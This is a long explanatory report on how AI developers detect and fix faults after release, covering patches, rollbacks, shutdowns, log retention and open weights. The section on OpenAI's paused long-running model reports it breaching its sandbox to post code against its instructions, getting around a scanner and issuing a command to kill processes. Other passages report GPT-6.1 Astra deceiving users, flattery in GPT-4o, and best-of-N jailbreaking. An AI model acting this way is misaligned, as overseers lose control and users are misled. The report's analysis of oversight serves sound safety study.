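OpenAI intended the update to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, scoring rules called reward signals rate them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes that each looked helpful alone had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery.

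The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the model because of the good results and later called this "the wrong call."

The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on users' ratings, and training had used the same kind of ratings as a reward. If people like flattery, as Sharma and colleagues' findings on Claude suggest, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

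OpenAI reversed the update very quickly by the standards of medicine, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a single weekend could expose a huge number of people. Most of the time before the first fix was spent noticing the problem. Once OpenAI concluded there was one, it issued new instructions within hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers look good. In June 2025 it rolled back another update, to the small reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the update, released less than a week earlier, was meant to improve the length of answers, but that automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The monitors could catch the fault without user complaints because they already checked for that kind of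 content.

### OpenAI's measurements of its October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of ChatGPT's default model that was supposed to respond better to people in distress. It estimated that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards than the version of August 15. OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Topic | Estimated fall in substandard responses in real use | Acceptable responses in automated tests, before and after | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
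|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The headline range comes from the first column of results. OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and then graded the model against them. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it graded the real conversations. It also attributed the improvement on suicide and self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards, so retraining can't account for all of it.

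The automated tests are weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer a random 10% of conversations badly. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is better. This selection may explain some of the jump from 27% to 92%.

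The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the answers improved, because people with relevant training judged more than 1,800 answers. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the model OpenAI used for its 65% to 80% estimate. They also came from a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some members of that network had written ideal answers for the company.

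All three methods show an improvement, so the update very probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain, and an outside group with its own standards could have found a noticeably smaller improvement.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI had to repair a model that only its own staff were using. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI reported on July 20 that the model had behaved in ways its tests had not covered. Earlier models usually gave up when a security control stopped them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

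In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's rules required entrants to submit their code publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and submitted the code.

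OpenAI could pause its own model, but it could not stop others from using the method in the submission. It closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest.

In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model deliberately got around it and told the user so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that checked one action at a time could miss what the model was working toward.

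OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which its models had been bad at.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. That judgment seems generous in at least one case, where the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine and did no damage only because the command timed out.

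The replay is also hard to interpret because OpenAI published no numbers and could not reconstruct every situation exactly.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for its candor and for taking the model offline. The pause was much easier because OpenAI had started with a small group, so no customers depended on the model.

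### How patches fail

A patch may work only on the cases that prompted it. Suppose a developer replays 100 conversations that went wrong, and the patched model handles all of them well. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to about 3% of such conversations. At 10,000 similar conversations a day, that would be up to 300 failures. The 3% limit applies only if future conversations resemble the ones in the replay, and people will phrase their questions in new ways.

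Safeguards also protect only the runs in which someone has switched them on. The day after OpenAI published its account of the paused model, it disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models responsible were running with reduced safeguards during hacking tests. The incident shows how a company can fix one use of its models while another stays exposed, though it doesn't show that the new monitor failed.

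Other patches work but break something else. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a two-sentence instruction that the company added to its coding tool, Claude Code, on April 16, 2026, because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The instruction was to limit most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one score fell by 3% in a broader set of tests run later, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

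Retraining carries a similar risk, because it changes the numbers that produce all of the model's other answers. After the October 2025 update, the model's accuracy on a test of about 4,000 factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. That decline may be acceptable in exchange for better answers to people in crisis, but a developer has to test unrelated abilities to discover it.

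GPT-6.1 Astra is a more serious example. OpenAI shelved the model because it deceived users and overstepped their requests. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had also become less lazy. These changes may be connected, since a model that works harder to finish a task is more likely to skip asking a question that might delay it.

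The next model can also lose part of an improvement. In November 2025, less than six weeks after the October update, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 Instant. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August version.

OpenAI had also compared the two models in a trial with real users, but bad answers to people in crisis are so rare that the results had wide margins of error. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, and a patch halves that rate. In a trial with 100,000 conversations per version, the developer would expect ten dangerous answers from the old version and five from the patched one. Chance alone would typically make the counts differ by about four, so the developer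 could not tell whether the patch had worked. With ten million conversations per version, the expected counts would be 1,000 and 500, and the improvement would be clear. For rare harms, a developer may therefore have to release a patch widely before it can show that the patch works.

A fix also needs a test for the behavior it is meant to remove. After the GPT-4o rollback, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the problem had gone away. OpenAI had restored an earlier version, but its release process had not included a sycophancy test for that version either. Even a good score on such a test would leave some doubt, because a model can learn to hide a behavior instead of losing it.

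Frequent patches can make the cause of a fault harder to find. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, including the word limit. Each made it worse for different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the faults. One fault was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Human and automated reviews missed it, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic now plans a more gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a waiting period to let problems appear.

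## Switching a model off and withdrawing a drug

If a developer has no patch for a serious fault, it can stop serving the model. The nearest equivalent in medicine is withdrawing a drug, which usually takes four steps:

1. **Signal.** Reports or studies suggest that the drug causes a harm.
2. **Review.** The regulator and the manufacturer examine the evidence and weigh the harm against the drug's benefits.
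3. **Decision.** If a new warning or a narrower use would not reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer withdraws the drug or the regulator revokes its license.
4. **Recall.** The manufacturer tells wholesalers and pharmacies to stop selling the drug and return their stock. Sometimes it also asks patients to return what they have at home.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured how long this takes. The table gives the median delay in years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in parentheses:

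| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

Some of the delay after the first report is reasonable, because a first report may describe a single patient. Case reports were the best evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, so regulators often had to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for something better. But earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. The improvement for newer drugs may also be smaller than it looks, because the review covers withdrawals only up to 2014. It could include a drug launched in 2000 only if some country withdrew it within 14 years.

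These delays run only until the first country withdraws a drug, and other countries may never follow. Of the 462 drugs, 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 (39%) in only one country. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* documents withdrawn drugs that appear on national lists of essential medicines.

Regulators can move faster in an emergency. In 1977 the US health secretary declared phenformin, a diabetes drug, an "imminent hazard" and suspended its approval without waiting for the usual hearing.

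### Partial restrictions and full shutdown

The developer of a hosted model has no stock to recall, and it can restrict the model without removing it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the options into five groups:

| What the developer restricts | How | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or serve only an approved list | A known group is misusing the model |
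| Amount of use | Cap the number of prompts, users or connected apps | The harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced misinformation |
| Features | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory of a conversation or limit what it does on its own | Some answers contain malware or virus designs |
| Purposes | Ban high-stakes uses or cut off tools such as web browsing | The model is too unreliable for work where mistakes are dangerous |
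| Everything | Take the model off the market, cut power to its machines or delete it | Nothing narrower contains the danger |

A developer can combine these measures, for example by cutting off the general public while still serving an approved list of emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues recommend choosing the triggers in advance and making some of them automatic, because an AI system can fail faster than people can meet to discuss it. None of these measures work on copies of the model outside the developer's control.

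O'Brien and colleagues also describe two early shutdowns. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had become abusive, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products relied on it.

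### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic received the order that afternoon, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). By late that night, the company had disabled both models for everyone.

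According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the restriction on users that the government had requested became a full shutdown because Anthropic could not easily restrict use by nationality. An account may come with an email address and a payment card, but neither proves citizenship. The developer may know even less about people who reach the model through another business's app. A developer that can't tell which users a partial restriction applies to may have to cut off everyone.

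Anthropic carried out the shutdown in hours. It is harder to judge whether the government was right to order it, because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case. Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concerns and called it a "misunderstanding." Lieu (2026), a Democratic congressman, writes in *AI is already too powerful* that the government acted because it had found the models' safeguards too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

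### GPT-4o's removal and return

A company can also bring back a model it has switched off. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers wanted the old model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

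OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to replace it with a newer product, so the episode doesn't show that the company would give way if it had found a serious danger. But OpenAI had needed to roll back an update to the same model that April because its responses were too flattering, and some of the people flattered into bad decisions may have been among those who most wanted the model back.

The second attempt to retire GPT-4o was more gradual. OpenAI made newer models warmer and more customizable, announced the retirement on January 29, 2026, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, for example, that would still be 500,000 people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the figure counts everyone, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher.

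Even then the removal was partial. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

### What a shutdown costs

A developer that switches off a model loses revenue from it, and some customers will move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a cautious company could therefore fall behind a less cautious one. This gives a developer a reason to wait for stronger evidence of harm, or to restrict the model only partially when shutting it down would be safer.

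Customers may need time to prepare. In February 2026, a customer asked on a Microsoft forum whether GPT-4o-mini would be retired from Microsoft's cloud service on March 31 (Patel, 2026: *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*), because they needed to switch models before a live system went down. They had more than six weeks before that date, but businesses using Fable 5 in June had no such notice.

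A sudden shutdown can also hurt people, so the case for one can depend on having a backup ready. Suppose a model causes 100 harms a day, as in the earlier example, but also prevents 200 similar ones, perhaps by warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines. Switching it off would result in 100 more harms a day. If the developer can instead move everyone to an older model that lacks the fault and prevents 180 harms a day, the move avoids the 100 harms but allows 20 that the newer model would have prevented.

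The 200 is the hardest of these numbers to find, because usage logs rarely show that an answer kept someone out of the hospital. A developer that counts only harms will shut its model down too readily, but assuming large benefits can justify leaving almost any model running.

The effect of switching off a chatbot is especially uncertain for people who use it for emotional support. Someone in a crisis could lose the one place they were willing to talk. But people who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' trial became less lonely. They had agreed to take part, though, and mostly used AI for productivity, so the result may not apply to someone who loses a chatbot without warning during a crisis.

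Medicine has the same problem, since stopping some drugs abruptly is dangerous, and a withdrawal can deprive patients of a treatment that works for them. Leftover pills are a risk after a withdrawal, but they can also give a patient a few days to see a doctor, whereas users of a hosted model lose access as soon as the provider switches it off.

### California's power over Waymo

California can order a company to stop its product rather than leave the decision to the company. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

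The DMV acted within a week of the first November incident, which Waymo said had caused no injuries or collisions. But similar incursions had happened in May, and earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped them. In a statement quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety," the same phrase the health secretary had used for phenformin.

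The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs its permit to operate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state adopted in April, which require companies to complete test miles and submit a structured safety case before commercial deployment. The DMV can then limit a fleet's size, location, speed or use in bad weather. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of being notified.

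These powers let the DMV leave Waymo's city rides alone, but Waymo has to demonstrate an effective fix before it can return to California's freeways. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The DMV can also impose broader restrictions. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost permission to deploy its cars and to test them without a human operator.

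The ban could still increase deaths if it moves passengers into human-driven cars that are more dangerous. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't settle this, because the comparison with human drivers left out freeways.

### Who can stop a frontier model

US law requires no similar permit for frontier models, the most capable AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how rules for these models have centered on safety frameworks that companies write and publish. So in June the Commerce Department used export controls, which Lieu calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies." Anthropic also objected to the process, but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent law.

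Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It borrows the term "deployment corrections". The bill would apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. These companies would have to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut the model down. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so and fine them up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

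Lieu presents the bill as a way to stop a model that "poses a catastrophic risk," but its text is narrower. The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitors
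- a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last three could happen before anybody is hurt. But evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough on its own. The definition also excludes structured testing, so a company could argue that the bill would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face that opens Lieu's article, because it began in a hacking test. The government could answer that the test stopped being controlled when the models escaped.

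Two other proposals include similar powers. Senate negotiators drafted one that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026: *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On November 19, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026: *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). None of the three proposals was law in early December 2026.

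Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. They cover only the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking users there and keep serving the model everywhere else.

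## Customer privacy and the missing parts of the log

A developer can search old conversations for a newly discovered fault only if someone kept them, and some conversations are never stored. Many businesses that send confidential material to a hosted model want zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. Other customers reach the model through a cloud company, and that company may hold the log rather than the developer.

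The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI kept in early December 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *Covered Models*, and on OpenAI's developer documentation. Anthropic calls its most capable models, all versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "covered models".

| Traffic | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's consumer apps | Prompts and answers | Set by Anthropic's consumer terms |
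| Covered models, business use | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default |
| Covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Prompts and answers, in the cloud company's systems | At least 30 days by default |
| Other Claude models under ZDR | Safety classifier results, but normally no text | Text goes after processing |
| ChatGPT's consumer plans | Chats | Set by the user's data settings |
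| OpenAI's API, default terms | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| OpenAI's API under ZDR | Normally no text, but images flagged as possible child abuse | Text goes after processing |
| OpenAI features that store conversations or files | Whatever the feature needs | Usually until the customer deletes it |

Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Who holds the log can depend on how a customer buys the model. On Amazon's cloud, Anthropic handles the retained data for customers who use Claude Platform on AWS, but the data stays with Amazon for those who use Bedrock.

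ZDR removes the text of a conversation, but Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI still collects usage statistics. Either company can also count requests, change the model or switch it off. But if the man who ate bromide had asked his question through a service with ZDR, the developer could have learned little more than that an account sent a request on a certain day and that no classifier flagged it.

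The missing conversations are also not a random sample. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to ask for zero data retention, and a wrong answer there can harm a patient or client who never used the model. Researchers may not learn much about those uses from studies of consumer chats.

### Misuse that no single exchange reveals

Without stored text, a classifier has to judge each exchange as it happens. It can catch a plain request for malware, but an attacker can spread the work across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. People who defend computer systems ask the same questions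 for their work.

A made-up example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and each of three questions is asked by 90% of attackers but only 5% of other users. Someone who asks one of the questions has about a 1 in 560 chance of being an attacker, so flagging everyone who asks it would be impractical. For someone who asks all three, the chance is 37%, assuming other users ask each question independently. Security professionals often ask all three, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 1 in 560.

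Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. This is a weaker argument for keeping text, because a developer that stores classifier results could notice hundreds of blocked requests from one account. Houze's attacker is harder to catch because there may be no flagged requests to count.

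Real attacks can be spread out too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions. Monitoring over time can also help honest customers. A thief using an employee's account may send requests that look normal individually but differ from the employee's usual ones, and an agent may keep working after its user has told it to stop.

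### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Customers with existing zero data retention (ZDR) contracts had to turn retention on to use the new model, though they could keep ZDR for older ones. By default nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

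Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, also declined because it did not want to expose its private test questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the retention rule and that the company might lose business if competitors did not follow. But it called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

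OpenAI did not follow. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software would look for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

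Anthropic changed its approach on September 1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that would let customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. By then the two companies largely agreed that software should watch for patterns over time and that staff did not need to read the text.

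| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
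| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | The customer sees all of it, OpenAI only its type and severity | The customer |
| Which people may read the text | Approved reviewers, if something flags it | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
| Who may act | Anthropic | OpenAI can enforce its rules, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer's security team |

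The last column describes a customer that chooses every protection Anthropic offers. Storage, keys and fully automated review are each optional.

In both new designs, the provider's software still has to read the text. A separate OpenAI product gives the customer a way to stop that. OpenAI encrypts the data with one set of keys, then encrypts those keys with a master key that only the customer holds. OpenAI's systems need the customer's permission to use the master key before they can read anything. If the customer withdraws permission, the stored text becomes unreadable, including to any safety monitor that depends on reading it.

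### Where the rollouts stand

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had reached its first customers by November 24, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). A day later, Pogorelec described it as a public beta, available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's Foundry service still to come. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on Google Cloud. The alerts, called Safety Cases, don't contain prompts or answers.

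In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, and later added Fable 5.2. So for almost twelve weeks, some organizations could use its newest models without the stored data it had called essential in August. The risk was smaller because the exemption covers a company's own internal applications, live classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. But live classifiers are bad at catching an attack split into harmless-looking requests.

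OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September. It now offers ZDR with Private Safety Processing to customers that set up their own storage, according to its documentation, which also refers to a technical white paper. 钛媒体's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* reported on November 26 that the system was one half of a privacy package for businesses. The other half, Private Inference, was in an early test with a few customers. It keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). If OpenAI can't read the prompts or answers, any safety check on them will have to run inside the isolated hardware too.

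OpenAI's promise of zero retention is also less firm than its August announcement suggested. Under its documentation, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after giving them written notice. It would then store their text in encrypted logs that its staff normally can't read. It can instead keep the exchanges its classifiers flag and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. For those customers, the arrangement would be much like Anthropic's June rule.

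### Alerts without the text

Letting only the customer read the text brings back some of the problems of voluntary reporting. Suppose Claude breaks into a customer's internal database. The customer's security team gets a Safety Case, investigates and cuts off Claude's access. Anthropic's staff learn the details only if the customer shares them, and a company may prefer not to discuss a break-in. By contrast, a drug manufacturer that hears of a suspected side effect has to pass the report on.

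OpenAI's version is better in this respect because the company learns how many alerts there were and of what type. But its staff can't replay the conversation to test a fix, or read a sample of alerts to find out how many were false alarms. If alerts about hacking doubled in a month, OpenAI would need its customers' help to tell whether the cause was a wave of attacks or a bad classifier update.

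Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the burden of investigation has been relocated rather than removed. A large bank has a security team that can investigate, but a small company may not. If the people who run an account are the attackers, an alert sent only to them is useless, though OpenAI could still suspend the account based on the alert's type and severity.

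The monitors also cover a limited set of dangers. Anthropic says their targets include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A hospital could receive a lot of bad medical advice without triggering an alert designed for attacks.

### What a 30-day window misses

Suppose a customer's agent copies confidential files on one day in January, nothing flags it, and nobody suspects a leak until August. If the provider deleted the transcript in February, it has no log left to search. Anthropic found its own January 2026 intrusion seven months later only because it still had its internal test transcripts.

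A fault that keeps happening is easier to find. If the agent copies files once a week, the last 30 days of transcripts will contain about four cases, which may be enough to find the cause and test a repair. But the developer can't count the earlier cases or notify the people they affected. If the developer replaced the model in June, the recent transcripts don't help either, because they all come from the new model.

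The window is also shorter than the time some harms take to appear. The man in the bromide case used bromide in place of table salt for three months before he went to the hospital. A service that deleted conversations after 30 days would have deleted his about two months before any doctor saw him.

Keeping flagged exchanges for longer helps with dangers that developers already know to look for. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account eight months before the shooting, and a two-year retention limit would preserve a record like that. But developers still delete the exchanges that nobody suspected at the time, so short retention removes the logs' advantage over voluntary reports where it matters most, in detecting dangers that nobody anticipated.

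Storing the text with customers could keep it available for longer. The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies, so a bank might keep a year of conversations. But a developer looking for a newly discovered fault would have to ask each customer to run the search, and some would refuse or have already deleted the text.

### The case against keeping more

Customers have good reasons not to let an AI company hold their conversations. Lawyers handle privileged documents, and banks have information that could move markets. Anthropic's own list of restricted-access material includes drug-safety reports, so a company that uses Claude to process side-effect reports may be unable to let Anthropic's staff check how well Claude handled them. Customers may also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts when they add another company that stores sensitive data. The Next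 Web points out that in Europe, retention by the provider is hard to reconcile with privacy law and the rules on health and financial records.

Stored text can also leak. If usage is steady, a provider that keeps conversations for a year could expose about twelve times as much text in a breach as one that keeps them for 30 days. Encryption and access controls reduce the risk, but some remains until the provider deletes the text.

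A provider can't always keep a promise to delete. In 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats users had erased. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because the company had never stored their conversations. That is a strong argument for ZDR. As of August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a lawsuit against the AI company could reach logs held on a customer's servers.

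Strict retention rules can also reduce safety. A hospital that refuses the 30-day rule may stay with an older Claude model under ZDR, where Anthropic normally keeps no text, or move to a competitor that monitors less.

These are good reasons to keep a law firm's or a hospital's text out of the developer's hands, but they don't require everyone to delete everything after 30 days. One compromise is to keep a sample. OpenAI already reserves the right to keep flagged content and a sample of requests, for automated review only, from some of the customers it excludes from ZDR. If a provider kept a random 1% of conversations for a year, a fault that affected 10,000 conversations would leave about 100 examples to study, and a breach would expose far less than if the provider kept everything. The sample would be little use for investigating a single break-in, because its transcript would have a 99%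 chance of being gone.

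## What developers lose when weights are released or models are copied

A customer's requests go through the provider's servers even with zero data retention, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without those servers.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers fixed in training, on a public site such as Hugging Face. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them and run the model, even offline. The developer receives no prompts or answers from these copies and may never learn that they exist.

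Each of the four advantages of hosting then depends on who runs the copy:

| | The developer hosts the model | Another company hosts a copy | Someone runs a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The developer has them | The hosting company has them, if it keeps any | The person running it has them, if anyone does |
| Exposure | The developer can count requests and accounts | The host can count its own share | Nobody can count the total |
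| Patches | Reach every user with the next message | Reach users when the host installs them | Arrive only if the owner wants them |
| Shutdown | Works for everyone at once | Needs each host to cooperate | The developer can't do it |

Downloads are a poor substitute for an exposure denominator, so dividing harms by downloads would give a meaningless rate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports more than three million monthly downloads of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. One download might serve a company's million customers, while a thousand others might come from an automated test that fetches the files every night.

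After releasing a model's weights, a developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the correction works only if the people running the model adopt it. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone within days. If it had published that version's weights, people who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using it.

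Drugs are easier to recall than released models. Packs of medicine carry batch numbers, and manufacturers record where they shipped each batch, so they can tell pharmacies exactly which packs to return. Leftover pills eventually run out or expire, but model files don't, and anyone who has them can make more copies. Casper and colleagues list tracing models and their modified versions among the field's unsolved problems. A model's output may not help with tracing either, because users can remove the hidden markers that would identify text or images as AI-generated.

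### Whether built-in safeguards last

Many safeguards, such as classifiers, are separate programs that run beside the model, and someone with a private copy can leave them out. The remaining safeguards are in the weights. The most common is training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

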